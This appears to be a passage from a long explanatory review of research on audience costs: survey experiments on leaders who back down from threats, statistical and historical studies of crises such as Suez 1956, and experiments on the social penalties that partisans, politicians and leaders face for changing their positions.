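In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz told some respondents that the president had backed down after receiving new information. According to Levy and colleagues, 39% approved of this president, compared with 33% for a president who had never become involved. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that the explanation removed any detectable penalty.

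Levy and colleagues used the same explanation for their two remaining groups. Respondents read that new information suggested intervening was not in the US interest or, if the president had backed in, that it was. They also read that military experts agreed.

| | Approval without explanation | Approval with new information | Approval of the consistent president |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backing out | 29% | 65% | 51% |
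| Backing in | 41% | 51% | 53% |

The president who backed out gained 36 points from the explanation, and the one who backed in gained 10. The explanation turned a 22-point penalty for backing out into a 14-point reward. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty on its own, and the intelligence had a slightly larger effect.

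The 14-point reward probably exaggerates how forgiving people are. Respondents who read about the president who backed out learned that experts supported keeping American forces at home, but those who read about the president who never made a threat weren't told this. Some of the 65% may have approved because they had better evidence that staying out was the right policy. A fairer comparison would add the same expert advice to the story about the president who never made a threat. If 75% then approved of that president, the audience cost would be 10 points.

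The result for lock-in is more secure. A president who had made a threat did better by fighting (53%) than by retreating without an explanation (29%), but did best by retreating with one (65%). The 53% came from people who had heard nothing from experts, and it would presumably have been lower if they had known that the experts opposed the war. In these experiments, at least, a leader who could show that the threat rested on a mistake was not locked in.

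Excusing leaders who back down for honest reasons could also weaken every threat. If any president could escape the penalty by claiming to have new information, a bluffer would do so too, and rivals would have no reason to fear the bluff. These experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because respondents were told as fact that the information had arrived and that the experts agreed, while a real president has to persuade people of both. Explanations will do the least harm to credibility when they are hard to fake, for instance when experts outside the government can examine the evidence and say publicly whether it justifies a retreat.

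In *Is There a Trump Effect*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested how justifications for backing down work for a real and unusually divisive leader. They ran their experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and varied whether the story named Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "the President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump about equally for backing down, and a justification for the retreat reduced their disapproval.

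### The wording of the threat and the president's party

In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) returned to the question of whether leaders can control, before any fighting begins, how large the penalty for backing down will be. Tomz had added military displays to a threat, whereas Trager and Vavreck varied its wording, in two large experiments on representative samples of Americans. They expected leaders to face a larger penalty for abandoning a precise threat. Kennedy's announcement that ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba would "be turned back" was precise because it specified an action people could watch for, while George H. W. Bush's statement that Iraqi aggression against Kuwait "will not stand" named no action.

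As expected, presidents who left a vague threat unfulfilled lost less approval than those who left a specific one unfulfilled. This supports part of Fearon's model, because leaders can apparently tie their hands more tightly by using stronger language, without moving any forces. It also means that the penalties of 16 points in Tomz's experiment and 22 in Levy's apply to particular wordings and do not measure how much the public values consistency in general.

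Trager and Vavreck also measured approval after every outcome in the standard model, which are staying out, winning a concession, backing down, winning a war and losing one. This let them compare backing down with fighting after a failed threat, including the possibility of defeat that Levy's story left open. A concession from the other country brought the highest approval, as most models assume. But a strong enough threat could lock a president in by making backing down so unpopular that the president would do better politically by fighting a war the country would not win.

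Americans disapproved of presidents who went back on a threat, and the president's party made no difference to this basic audience cost. But Democratic presidents had higher approval than Republican ones after losing a war, and Republican presidents had higher approval than Democratic ones among independent voters after peaceful outcomes. Support from the other party in Congress helped most when it went against that party's reputation. Republican support raised approval of Democratic presidents who chose peace, and Democratic support raised approval of Republican presidents who went to war.

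These judgments sometimes gave Democratic presidents a political reason to fight a losing war that achieved nothing rather than stay out, particularly when Republicans in Congress criticized them. Republican presidents had strong reasons to stay out of losing wars. Party can therefore change whether a leader is locked into a threat even if it does not change the audience cost. If the audience cost is 20 points, a president who would lose 15 points by fighting will carry out the threat, while one who would lose 25 will back down.

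### What the other side expects

Takei and colleagues tested whether a rival would expect the penalty by describing a threat against the respondents' own country. In October 2025 they recruited 1,404 Americans through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and described a dispute set in 2035. An unnamed Country A objects to an American military base in a neighboring country. In some versions, Country A's leader threatens to remove the base by force unless the United States withdraws. The United States says the base will stay, and Country A does nothing.

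Respondents then said whether they thought the people of Country A approved of their leader. The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower when the leader had made an empty threat than when the leader had made no threat. Ordinary Americans thus expected foreigners to punish their leaders for empty threats, much as Americans did in the earlier experiments.

The experiment also varied whether Country A was a democracy or a dictatorship. Fearon's argument implies that the drop should be larger in a democracy, but it was 27.1 points in the democracy and 30.0 points in the dictatorship, a difference that was not statistically significant. With roughly 350 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of a few points, but it showed no sign of a large democratic advantage.

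Before respondents learned how the crisis ended, Takei and colleagues also asked them how likely Country A was to attack if the base stayed. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 points for a dictatorship. Takei and colleagues conclude that both kinds of leader can tie their hands effectively. The evidence supports only part of that conclusion, because a threat may be believable for reasons other than domestic punishment. The leader might lose face with other governments, or making the threat might suggest that the leader cares about the base. To show that domestic punishment is responsible, an experiment would have to vary the punishment and observe a change in belief. The closest this experiment came was varying the type of government, which had no detectable effect.

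The approval question also leaves out what happens to the leader. Respondents may well have thought that people under a dictator would disapprove as much as voters but could do much less about it. Whether ordinary Americans expect the penalty is only indirect evidence of whether the officials deciding what to do about the base would expect it.

### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The experiments guarantee two of the conditions for an audience cost: a clear commitment and an audience that notices when it is broken. Respondents read the president's threat and, moments later, what the president did. A real public may hear the threat in passing and stop following the story before the leader retreats. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argue in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that real leaders rarely make threats clear enough for the public to tell when they have been broken. Trager and Vavreck's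 results make this criticism more serious, since respondents punished leaders less for backing down from vague threats, even though they had just read them.

Most of the leaders were also hypothetical, with no record, admirers or other policies, so respondents could judge only their handling of the crisis. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf show that people still penalize a leader they already love or hate for backing down. But their respondents also judged one episode at a time, whereas voters weigh a broken threat against the economy and everything else a government has done.

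The experiments are a good test of whether people mind a leader breaking a commitment, but they provide much less evidence about whether people would act on it. A respondent gives up nothing by clicking "disapprove", while changing a vote means giving up whatever else the leader offers. Trager and Vavreck treat approval as a reasonable stand-in for a leader's electoral incentives because it is closely related to the chance of winning. They also mention Vavreck's research on presidential campaigns, which found that it is difficult to build a winning campaign on foreign policy. A 22-point fall in approval of how a president handled one crisis need not mean a fall in votes of anywhere near that size.

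Finally, most of these experiments left out any public argument about the retreat. Levy and colleagues deliberately avoided phrases such as "backed down" and "gave up", which might have biased the answers. In a real crisis, the opposition would use those words, and the president's allies would talk about prudence and new intelligence. This could make the penalty larger or smaller than the one measured. Trager and Vavreck included reactions from Congress and found that political cues sometimes affected support for a president more than whether the president won or lost a war.

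## Statistical and historical records of real crises

Studies of real crises face the selection problem that survey experiments avoid. *Looking for Audience Costs* (Schultz, 2001) uses a formal model and simulated crises to show that this problem makes audience costs look smaller than they are and hides part of the difference between democracies and other governments.

That difference can vanish. In this example with invented figures, the penalty for backing down is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40 points of support in a democracy, and from 0 to 20 in an autocracy. Every leader whose threat fails would lose 12 points by fighting, so leaders back down only when the penalty is below 12.

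| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average audience cost facing all leaders | 20 | 10 |
| Share of leaders who back down when a threat fails | 30% | 60% |
| Average audience cost among those who back down | 6 | 6 |

In the example, a researcher who studied only the retreats would conclude that democracies and autocracies punish them equally, even though the average penalty is twice as large in democracies. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, cite a test of this kind by Christopher Gelpi and Joseph Grieco, which suggested that democratic leaders face no extra punishment for backing down. We would expect that result under the conditions in the example, but also if audience costs did not exist.

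Snyder and Borghard accept that selection matters but think Schultz's argument goes too far. A leader who runs no risk of punishment sends no signal, and leaders do sometimes fail to carry out their threats. The example partly supports them, because selection shrinks the visible penalty in democracies from 20 points to 6 but doesn't eliminate it. A record with no punished retreats at all would therefore still count against the theory.

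Researchers can also test audience cost theory without observing any punishment, by counting how often leaders and their rivals back down. Leaders who face heavier penalties for retreating should do so less often, and rivals who know this should give way more often.

### Whether democracies' threats work better

Much of this research uses the Militarized Interstate Disputes dataset, a catalog of threats, displays and uses of force between states since 1816. *Audience costs and interstate crises* (Partell and Palmer, 1999) used data on such disputes to test Fearon's predictions about which side prevails. Partell and Palmer found that leaders of democracies were less likely to back down, and concluded that the results strongly supported Fearon's model. But the balance of national capabilities also affected who won, which the model does not predict.

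In *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, Gartzke and Lupu list several other findings that seemed to favor the theory. Joe Eyerman and Robert Hart found less activity within crises when both sides were democracies, as Fearon had predicted. Gelpi and Michael Griesdorf found that signals of resolve improved a challenger's chances in crises between democracies from 1918 to 1994. Schultz found that the targets of disputes resisted democratic challengers less often than other challengers.

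Schultz's finding counts against the view that elections simply make leaders reluctant to fight, since targets would then have more reason to resist them. It is much weaker evidence that voters punish broken promises. Schultz's own explanation is that an opposition party's support for a threat shows the target that the country is united behind it, while its objections give the target reason to doubt the threat. Democratic governments may also be better at choosing threats that will succeed. And because they rarely dispute territory, the issue most likely to lead to war, their targets may have less to lose by giving in.

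Weeks used the same measure, resistance by the target, to compare democracies with different kinds of autocracy. Democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. They did have one over some, including regimes in which one ruler controls the people who might otherwise remove him. Weeks expected the audience to be powerless in those regimes.

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser raised a more basic problem in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012). Many cases in the standard datasets contain no relevant threat. Two countries may clash on a border without either leader having demanded anything, and such a case cannot show whether threats work. Downes and Sechser therefore built a dataset of only military threats and their outcomes, and found no relationship between a country's type of government and whether its threats succeeded.

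Douglas Gibler, Steven Miller and Erin Little then spent five years checking the disputes data against the historical record. They recommended dropping 251 cases, more than a tenth of the total, because they found no military incident or found it already counted elsewhere in the dataset. With the corrected data, they found no difference between democracies and other governments in how often their targets resisted, and suggested that earlier findings might rest largely on poor coding. *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, a rejoinder from the scholars who maintain the data, reports that the recommended changes made little difference to the core findings of two published studies.

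Even if the rejoinder is right about the data in general, the evidence that democracies make more effective threats now looks weak, because Downes and Sechser did not find the advantage in a separate dataset. This counts against Fearon's prediction about democracies, but it is weaker evidence against the existence of audience costs. As Gartzke and Lupu point out, democracies would also have no advantage if autocrats could generate audience costs just as well. Selection could also hide a real advantage, because a dataset of threats includes only those that leaders chose to make. If democratic leaders used their greater credibility to attempt harder demands, their success rate might be no higher than that of other leaders.

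### Estimating the cost from behavior

Structural estimation deals with selection more directly. Researchers model the choices facing each government, treat the audience cost as an unknown, and find the value that makes the recorded behavior most probable. Governments reveal something about the cost when they hold firm as well as when they back down, so the method can in principle estimate penalties that nobody incurred.

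Kurizaki and Whang (2015), in *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes*, applied this method to crises between the world wars. They estimated that leaders under various kinds of government face audience costs and that democratic leaders face larger ones. These costs could be large enough to cause lock-in, especially in highly democratic states. But they assumed that audience costs depend only on a country's democracy score, so their model could not detect differences in these costs between equally democratic countries.

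In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco dropped that assumption and estimated a separate cost for each country. They followed 179 pairs of countries month by month from 1993 to 2007. Every month, each government could keep the peace, take a step such as a threat or a show of force, or attack. About 95% of the months were peaceful.

The estimates showed a penalty for backing down in every country, although the method did not require them to. Democracies had larger audience costs on average, but the correlation between costs and a standard democracy score was only 0.18. Costs tended to be larger where the press was free. They were smaller in democracies with long-standing rivals, such as South Korea, Israel and India, perhaps because voters there give leaders more freedom to avoid a dangerous war. The estimates also partly supported Weeks. Personalist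 dictators faced smaller costs than democratic leaders, while autocrats constrained by a civilian elite faced costs that did not differ significantly from those in democracies.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then calculated what would happen in their model if one country's audience cost rose. The table counts each pair of countries twice, once from each side.

| Effect of raising a country's audience cost | Share of cases |
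|---|---|
| The country backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent backs down more often | 75% |
| The country starts more disputes | 81% |
| Its opponent starts fewer disputes | 84% |
| The two countries spend more time at peace | 65% |

A country that finds it harder to back down becomes bolder, because it expects others to give way. Others respond by provoking it less, and in most pairs of countries this deterrent effect is stronger. Israel and Lebanon are an exception. When Lebanon's audience costs rise in the model, the two countries start fewer disputes, but their disputes last three or four months longer because backing down is harder, and the long-run chance of peace falls.

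These percentages describe the model's behavior and are not counts of events. The model's audience cost is also broader than a penalty for breaking a commitment. A country incurs it whenever it de-escalates before its opponent does, whether or not its leader made a public promise, and the model has no separate term for losing what was in dispute. Some of the estimated penalty may therefore be a substance cost. The study provides good evidence that governments act as if backing down carries a substantial penalty, but it cannot show how much of that penalty comes from what their leaders said.

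### Why historians find so few

To find out why leaders backed down or held firm, researchers have to read what the leaders and their critics said at the time. Snyder and Borghard did this for crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They chose the cases that looked most favorable to the theory, either because the ultimatum was clear or because politics at home seemed to have trapped the leader. They still found hardly any audience costs, and give four reasons why.

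In a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the leader did not already have. Leaders usually warned of "grave consequences" without giving a time, a place or an action. Those who did issue clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight. A vague threat gives a leader several ways to back down, since the leader can later argue that the rival did something the threat didn't cover, or that a boycott was enough to carry it out.

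Publics also care more about the policy than about whether it matches the leader's words. Chaudoin (2012) raises the same doubt, noting that the theory assumes people strongly prefer consistency, although they are also likely to have strong views on the policy itself. For Snyder and Borghard, the most convincing evidence of an audience cost would be a public that opposed military action, heard its leader threaten it, and then punished the leader for not following through. They found no clear case of this. When publics did punish a leader, they had generally wanted a tougher policy before the leader made any threat.

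This is a harder test than the theory requires. A dovish public might be relieved that a leader backed down and still think less of the leader than if there had been no threat, but an ordinary opinion poll would measure only the relief.

National honor matters to the public too, but it can suffer without a broken promise. After Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979, President Jimmy Carter waited until the following April to threaten military action to free the hostages. Earlier that month, 71% of Americans already agreed that the crisis had made their country look "weak and helpless". In December, long after a failed rescue mission, the figure was 70%. Carter suffered politically for the crisis, but the empty threat seems to have added little to the humiliation.

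The last reason is that authoritarian rivals do not seem to reason about audience costs as the theory requires. Mao Zedong reportedly treated criticism in the Indian press as a sign of what the Indian government wanted. Khrushchev assured Kennedy in 1961 that the United States could leave Berlin without losing prestige. He later sent missiles to Cuba even though his foreign minister had warned him that they would cause a political explosion in the United States. Ordinary Americans in Takei and colleagues' experiment did expect a foreign public to punish an empty threat, but the experiment had just described such a threat to them.

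### The Suez ultimatum

The Suez crisis of 1956 is the clearest of Snyder and Borghard's cases. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal on 26 July after the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for the Aswan Dam. The British and French prime ministers, Anthony Eden and Guy Mollet, decided to take the canal back. France secretly invited Israel to invade Egypt, which would give Britain and France a pretext to intervene.

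Israel attacked Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then demanded that both armies withdraw ten miles from the canal within twelve hours and that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. They threatened to intervene in "whatever strength may be necessary" if these demands were not met. Egypt refused, and Britain and France began bombing its airfields on 31 October. Several days later, they had troops only at the northern end of the canal. The Soviet Union was threatening missile attacks on London and Paris, and the United States was threatening to cut off Britain's access to dollars when the pound was already in trouble. Britain and France accepted a cease-fire on 6 November and began to withdraw.

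The British had never been keen on the ultimatum, as Gallup's polls show.

| Date in 1956 | Question | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Should Britain threaten to send troops if Egypt rejects its proposals? | 34% | 49% |
| 1–2 November | Is military action right? | 37% | 44% |
| December | Was military action right? | 49% | 36% |
| December | Was it right to accept the cease-fire? | 53% | 34% (wanted to continue) |

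A few days after the cease-fire, 53% agreed with the way Eden had handled the Middle East. Labour attacked him for using force at all, and others attacked him for lying to Parliament about the arrangement with Israel. Fifteen Conservatives who had favored force from the start abstained in a confidence vote, which the government easily survived. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, although some in his party may have encouraged him to go. The Conservatives won the next election with a larger majority. In France, satisfaction with Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March.

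The ultimatum also failed to impress Nasser. According to one of his advisers, he had planned to go into hiding and lead a guerrilla war, but dropped the idea after watching film of a huge antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square. Eden's accountability to the public made his threat less believable because the public visibly opposed it.

One objection is that Britain and France did carry out part of their threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had achieved what the ultimatum promised. A more serious difficulty is that the ultimatum was never meant to extract a concession. Eden and Mollet wanted a reason to attack, and they stopped their attack because a more powerful ally forced them to. Voters may have seen this more as a failed war than as a broken promise. No poll could show how they would have rated Eden if he had issued no ultimatum and stayed out. Still,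 Suez shows that a democratic government can fail to enforce a very public ultimatum without any obvious penalty.

### Disputed cases

Scholars disagree about whether the 1962 war between China and India was a case of lock-in. In September 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru began publishing the two governments' letters about their mountain border, and Indians first learned of the dispute. Nehru reportedly told a colleague that he would lose office if he agreed to exchange territory. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow concluded that Nehru had become trapped by public passions he had helped to arouse. Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru favored a hard line all along, expected India to win, and chose to move troops forward at the end of 1960, when public interest had died down. In their view, Indians objected to giving land to an aggressor and cared little about Nehru's credibility.

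That would make the penalty a substance cost, though Nehru's own publicity had helped create it. Schelling gives a similar example of negotiators who turn the public against concessions before a conference begins. Publicity can take away a leader's freedom to retreat even if nobody minds inconsistency, and a definition of audience costs based on broken promises leaves out such cases.

Historians have also drawn different conclusions about Fashoda, the confrontation between Britain and France on the upper Nile in 1898. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, published his uncompromising diplomatic correspondence. Schultz quotes observers who thought that publishing it had locked the government into its position. But the British public was furious as soon as it learned that the French were there, and before Salisbury published anything, hard-liners in the cabinet were pressing him to stand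 firm. If public anger explains both the publication and the refusal to compromise, the publication may have made little difference.

In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (2012), Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers, including Fashoda and the Cuban missile crisis, and found no evidence that audience costs played a part. They are harder to rule out for Cuba than for Fashoda, because Kennedy's tapes recorded more concern about domestic politics than his remark about the September warning suggests on its own. The day after Kennedy announced the blockade, his brother Robert told him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed.

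Yet most Americans had wanted tougher measures against Castro before Kennedy issued his warning, and Bundy later explained that the administration had issued it for domestic political reasons. Much of the public would probably have punished inaction with or without the warning. The warning also required little of the administration, as McNamara recognized when he told the advisers, "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?"

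The penalty was clearer in an older case. In 1863 British Prime Minister Lord Palmerston warned that anyone who attacked Denmark would not have Denmark alone to contend with. Prussia and Austria invaded the following year, and Britain stayed out. The House of Lords censured the government, which survived a similar motion in the House of Commons by 18 votes. In a 2021 article on the crisis, Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy argue that leaders may be unaware of audience costs. If the mechanism works at all, it may be something leaders learn to use rather than a permanent feature of international politics.

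This would matter for the selection problem, which arises only if leaders foresee the penalty. Leaders who don't foresee it won't try to avoid it, so historians should find audience costs most easily in periods before leaders had learned about them. The scarcity of cases after 1945 might then mean that leaders had learned to be careful, but it might equally mean that publics had stopped minding when leaders backed down, or had never minded.

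### A mechanism that leaves few traces

Gartzke and Lupu share the critics' doubts about audience costs but are not convinced by the critics' case histories. Audience cost theory explains how public threats become credible, which is harder to establish than whether they are credible. A randomized trial, for instance, can show that a drug relieves symptoms without showing how. Historians can often trace causes that statistical studies miss, but here they would have to know what a leader intended by a speech and how a rival interpreted it.

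A leader who makes a threat in order to trap himself has reasons to keep that intention off the record. Citizens who learned of it might be less willing to punish him for backing down. Leaders may also lack the time or self-knowledge to write such things down, and the theory requires only that they sense a connection between breaking their word and getting into trouble. A lack of documents is therefore poor evidence that audience costs played no role. Newspapers may also fail to report that a leader has broken a commitment.

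This answer works well against arguments about what leaders had in mind, but less well against arguments about what publics did. Voters have no reason to conceal their anger, so it should show up in polls, speeches and elections even if the leader's strategy never does. Little of it showed up in Britain after Suez. Gartzke and Lupu also concede in a footnote that the difficulty of testing the theory is, on its face, a point against it.

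### Whether vagueness is a sign of fear

Snyder and Borghard treat vague threats as evidence against audience cost theory, since a leader who makes a vague threat can still back down without breaking his word. A defender of the theory can reply that leaders would not keep their threats vague unless they feared being punished for backing down from specific ones. Trager and Vavreck's experiments on vague and specific threats give this reply some support.

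Stated that broadly, however, the reply fits almost any record. If a leader makes a clear threat and carries it out, defenders can say that fear of the audience kept the leader from backing down. If the leader makes a vague threat or none, they can say that the same fear discouraged a clear one. Only a leader who abandons a clear threat and goes unpunished could count against the theory, and defenders can usually find something unusual about such a case, as they can with Suez.

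Leaders have other reasons to be vague. Glenn Snyder and Diesing thought leaders wanted to find out how far a rival would go before deciding how far to go themselves. Fearon acknowledged in 1997 that leaders often make ambiguous threats and then retreat, which his model does not predict. Snyder and Borghard report that he suggested leaders might want to avoid challenging the rival's reputation, upsetting doves at home, or encouraging an ally to start a fight.

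The reply is falsifiable only if it predicts when leaders will be vague. One test is to compare public threats with private ones, which voters cannot hear. Another is to compare leaders whom an audience could remove with leaders who have nothing to fear from an audience.

| Kind of threat | If leaders fear an audience cost | If leaders want to keep their options open |
|---|---|---|
| Public, by a leader whom an audience could remove | vague | vague |
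| Private, by the same leader | clearer | vague |
| Public, by a leader whom no audience could remove | clearer | vague |

The comparisons would have to be between leaders who were about equally willing to fight, since those who have already decided on war tend to speak clearly. Private threats can also leak, so a nervous leader might be careful even in private. Snyder and Borghard graded the clarity of American threats since 1945, but only to help choose cases. They warn against using the grades for statistics.

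The few relevant cases do not support the reply. Carter's early warnings to Iran about harming the hostages were vague in private as well as in public. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, President Eisenhower hedged his threats to China to avoid a belligerence cost and win over Americans who opposed a war. When he later spoke of using atomic weapons "just as you would use a bullet", there was an outcry, and he softened his position again. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates also count against the view that the penalty makes leaders timid, since in their model larger audience costs usually lead countries to start more disputes.

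If better evidence showed that leaders are vague because they fear the penalty for backing down, it would support only part of Fearon's argument. The penalty would exist, but it would add credibility only to clear threats, and the leaders who made those had usually already decided to fight.

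## Experiments on people, politicians and companies that change position

A leader who stays vague for fear of an audience's reaction may be wrong about what that reaction would be. Historians can rarely tell, because the reaction was never tested. Psychologists can compare expected and actual reactions in ordinary people by asking some to predict a penalty and others to impose it. Their experiments, and similar ones on politicians and companies, also resemble the situation of an organization that revises a public view more closely than a military crisis does.

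### Predicting rejection by one's own side

*Overestimating the Social Costs of Political Belief Change* (Spelman, Elnakouri and colleagues, 2025) examines US Democrats and Republicans who move away from their party's usual view. It reports five main studies and five supplementary ones, with more than 4,500 participants in total.

The first study had 500 participants, each of whom held their party's usual view on abortion, immigration or gun control. Some, the predictors, imagined switching to the other party's view and estimated how much a fellow party member would exclude, ignore, reject, disrespect and criticize them, on a scale from 1 to 7. The others, the reactors, read about a fellow party member who had made the same switch and rated how much they themselves would treat that person in these ways. Predictors expected an average of 3.95, and reactors reported 2.59. The gap was similar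 for both parties and all three issues.

Reactors may have only wanted to look tolerant, so the second study gave them something to lose. Spelman and colleagues paired 278 people for a five-minute online conversation. Partners belonged to the same party and shared a view on one issue. The researchers then told one partner that the other had watched a balanced video and now agreed with that view one point less on a seven-point scale. Nobody had actually watched a video, and the supposed mind-changers knew what their partners would be told and predicted how they would respond. Both partners expected to work together on a task for a bonus of ten cents.

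| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Social penalty, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.14 | 2.02 |
| Partners who asked to work with someone else | 19% | 8% |
| Cents the partner would keep, out of ten | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Of the 139 predictors, 110 expected a harsher rating than their partner gave. The gap between what predictors expected and what reactors did was 1.12 standard deviations for the ratings but only 0.36 for the money. The money is better evidence that reactors meant what they said, because being generous cost them half a cent. But that is too small a sum to tell us much about how people behave when more is at stake.

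People might feel worse imagining a change of mind than making one for a good reason, so two further studies used people who really had changed their minds. In one, 147 predictors had moved away from their party's view after writing an essay for the other side, and the gap between the rejection they expected and the rejection reactors reported was 0.53 standard deviations. In the other, all 620 participants had departed from their party on some issue in the past year, and the gap was 0.83. The average gap across the main studies was about 0.85. If the answers follow a bell curve, this means the average predictor expected more rejection than about 80% of reactors reported.

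Reactors in one study still penalized people who had switched on a party issue, rating them −0.25 on a scale from −3 to 3, slightly below neutral, though predictors had expected −1.05. In *The costs of being open-minded*, Stafford describes other experiments in which people thought less of a member of their own side who merely chose to learn more about someone on the other side. That penalty was smaller, but still present, when the person on the other side was a more typical supporter.

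### How much of the fear is about the group

None of these comparisons includes a person who never changed their mind, so the gap between expected and actual dislike does not come only from misjudging the audience cost. People tend to overestimate how much others dislike them, whatever they have said about abortion. Spelman and colleagues compared issues that divide the parties with issues that do not, to separate this general pessimism from fear of one's own party.

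In the first version, the neutral issues included whether the post office should deliver five or six days a week. Such questions are also less important than abortion, so in the next two versions the researchers told some participants that an issue split the parties and told others that the same issue did not. The issue was either online gambling or the government's use of AI for surveillance. Subtracting the answers for neutral issues from the answers for party issues gives the extra rejection that comes from crossing party lines.

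| Participants | Extra rejection predictors expected | Extra rejection reactors reported |
|---|---|---|
| 393 (different issues) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 282 (same issues) | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 596 (same issues) | 1.3 | 0.6 |

People predicting the penalty overestimated this part of it by a factor of two to four. General pessimism cannot explain the error, because the subtraction removes its effect.

Spelman and colleagues think people overestimate how disloyal a change of mind will make them look. On issues that divided the parties, predictors in the first two versions expected to seem much less loyal than reactors judged them to be. They made almost no such error on other issues. In the third and largest version, predictors underestimated how loyal they would seem on both kinds of issue, so loyalty did not explain why the gap was wider for party issues. In the published abstract, Spelman (2026) writes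 only that the inflated expectations "may reflect" a concern about disloyalty.

The study of 620 people tested the explanation more directly. Before making their predictions, some predictors listed three things they had done for their party, and others listed three things they had done against it. The first group expected rejection of 3.33 and the second 3.87, while reactors reported 2.36. Remembering past loyalty therefore seems to narrow the gap between predicted and reported rejection, though most of it remained. The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the study had no group of predictors who listed nothing. Reactors, who also made no list, felt almost as loyal to their party as the people who listed loyal acts, so much of the difference between the two groups of predictors may come from listing disloyal acts.

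### When people act on an exaggerated fear

People decide whether to keep a commitment based on the penalty they expect for breaking it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mistaken policy does an organization 8 units of harm. Dropping it would do 5 units of harm through lost support, but the organization's leaders expect 10. They keep the policy, so the organization suffers 8 units of harm instead of 5. Fear alone has locked them in, and this can last because leaders who never reverse a position never discover that their supporters would have forgiven them.

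The same fear makes the organization's original promise more believable, but only to outsiders who know about the fear. An outsider who judged the supporters correctly, and assumed the leaders did too, would expect the leaders to drop the policy and would put little trust in the promise.

There is some evidence that people act on this fear. Spelman and colleagues surveyed 131 partisans who had changed their minds in the previous year. Those who expected harsher reactions were more likely to keep quiet about it, but the correlation was only 0.22, and people who keep quiet for another reason may then imagine harsher reactions. In the experiment with 393 participants, predictors who imagined changing their minds on a party issue rated their likelihood of keeping quiet at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for a neutral issue. Random assignment makes this result more convincing, although the experiment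 measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

Spelman and colleagues warn that they studied Americans in a polarized period, and that each person judged only one other, usually a stranger. An organization faces many people at once, some of whom know it well and have given it money or years of work. Its average supporter might react as mildly as people did in these experiments while a few important supporters left. Organizations may also predict reactions better than individuals do, since they can ask their supporters first. These experiments are good evidence that people exaggerate the penalty for changing their minds, but much weaker evidence that foundations or companies do.

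### Politicians who move towards or away from voters

Spelman's predictors had all moved, or imagined moving, away from the people who would judge them. A politician who changes position moves away from some voters and toward others. Michael Tomz, who ran the first experiment on empty threats, later studied such changes with Robert Van Houweling and found that they can hurt politicians. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2016) reports two survey experiments in which the harm varied by issue and was smaller when more time had passed since the change.

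Individual voters preferred a candidate who switched to their view over one who kept a view they disliked. But according to a summary by the political science site Poliscidata, switching could reduce a candidate's support in the electorate as a whole unless a supermajority already held the new view. The invented ratings below, out of 100, show how both can be true.

| | Voters who prefer the new position | Voters who prefer the old position |
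|---|---|---|
| Candidate keeps the old position | 30 | 70 |
| Candidate switches to the new position | 55 | 25 |

Voters who prefer the new position like the candidate better for switching, but still rate the candidate 15 points below the 70 they would have given someone who had held it all along. This gap is an inconsistency cost. Voters who prefer the old position rate the candidate lower because they no longer agree, and slightly lower still for changing. If 60% of voters prefer the new position, the candidate averages 46 by staying and 43 by switching. If 70% prefer it, the averages are 42 and 46. In this example, switching raises the candidate's average rating only when more than about 64% of voters prefer the new position.

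An advocacy group may find that threshold harder to reach than a politician does. Its donors and members chose it because they liked its old position, so they probably hold that position more often than the public does. The group may therefore lose the agreement of the people who fund it even when it moves towards public opinion.

*Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch, 2022) compared politicians who kept their campaign position on asylum seekers after taking office with others who changed it. In the experiment, which had 2,694 respondents and six conditions, changing position lowered a politician's favorability and perceived competence, while keeping it raised both. The difference between the two therefore combines a punishment for changing with a reward for consistency, as it may in the experiments by Tomz and Levy on threats. Gooch also found that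 criticism of a change could backfire, so an opponent who calls a politician a flip-flopper does not necessarily increase the penalty.

### Positions taken on moral grounds

How a politician first defended a position also affects the audience cost of abandoning it. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) summarizes 15 experiments on this by Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt, with nearly 6,000 participants. In one, nearly 800 people read about a member of Congress who had taken a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. The member gave either a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice") or a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. The member then changed sides, again for either a moral or a practical reason.

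Participants rated politicians who had changed from a moral position as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had changed from a practical one, but did not rate them as more courageous. Other experiments replaced the politician with a manager choosing an environmentally friendly supply system, or with business leaders deciding whether to use sex to sell products. Some of the 15 experiments found no significant effect, but together they supported the result. Fradera calls the effect modest.

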